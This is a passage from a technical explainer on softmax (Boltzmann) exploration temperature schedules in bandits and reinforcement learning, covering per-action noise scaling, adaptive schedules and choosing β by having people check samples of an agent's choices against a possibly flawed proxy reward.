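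Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' main proposal gives each action its own temperature. Ordinary softmax adds Gumbel noise of the same scale to every value. They multiply the noise for action i by C/√Nᵢ, where Nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried it. With their recommended C of 0.5 for rewards of 0 or 1, the multiplier is 0.25 after four tries and 0.005 after 10,000. An action that has had a few unlucky results therefore gets another chance, while noise has little effect on the values of actions the agent has tried many times. The total regret grows at most in proportion to K·ln²(T)/Δ, and the agent doesn't need to know T or Δ.

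They tested this with ten actions over a million rounds. Nine gave a reward of 1 half the time, and the best did so 51% of the time. Some ordinary schedules did reasonably well with a lucky choice of constants. When the researchers set the best action's first 5,000 rewards to zero, every ordinary schedule failed to identify that action. The corrected version still performed well, as did UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty. *Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) instead proposes adding a small amount of exploration that ignores the estimates.

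These methods work because more observations make the estimates more accurate. More trips won't fix a danger score that leaves out a harm. With C = 0.5, the noise on each route becomes smaller than a constant error of 0.1 after about 41 trips on it. The correction also makes the agent more willing to try actions it has rarely taken. That is right for learning, but a designer worried about unknown dangers might want the agent to avoid such actions.

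*Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that a softmax policy settles on a stable distribution of actions if the temperature is high enough, even if the linear model it uses to estimate rewards is wrong. However, that distribution may be harmful.

Newer schedules respond to what happens in training. *Thermodynamics of Reinforcement Learning Curricula* (2026) proposes a schedule that lowers the temperature slowly while rewards vary a lot and faster once they are steady. In a test on a simulated humanoid, SAC's standard tuning lowered the temperature so quickly that the policy became almost deterministic, and then had to raise it again. The paper's schedule also doesn't account for whether the rewards are accurate.

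### Choosing β from checked outcomes

A designer can also set β by checking what the agent does. The designer can start near β = 0, have people judge a sample of the agent's choices, and use those judgements to estimate the covariance between true value and the proxy reward. Average true value stops rising when this covariance reaches zero, so the designer should raise β only while the estimate stays positive.

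In the earlier example with 100 actions, one of which causes a harm of 2, the covariance reaches zero near β = 2. The harmful action then makes up 5.2% of choices, so a sample of 50 has a 7% chance of missing it. If the designer misses it and goes on to β = 4, the action's share rises to 16%, and another sample of 50 will almost certainly include it. Checking samples suits language models, because people can judge their answers before anyone acts on them, whereas a robot may have to do the harm before anyone can record it.

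Rare and severe harms are much harder to catch this way. When the robot started from the drivers' habits and used softmin at β = 4.7, it took the shortcut on 0.1% of trips, so a sample of 50 trips has a 95% chance of missing it. But if each use of the shortcut does damage of 1,000, the extra damage of 0.9 per trip exceeds the 0.22 improvement in the average score.
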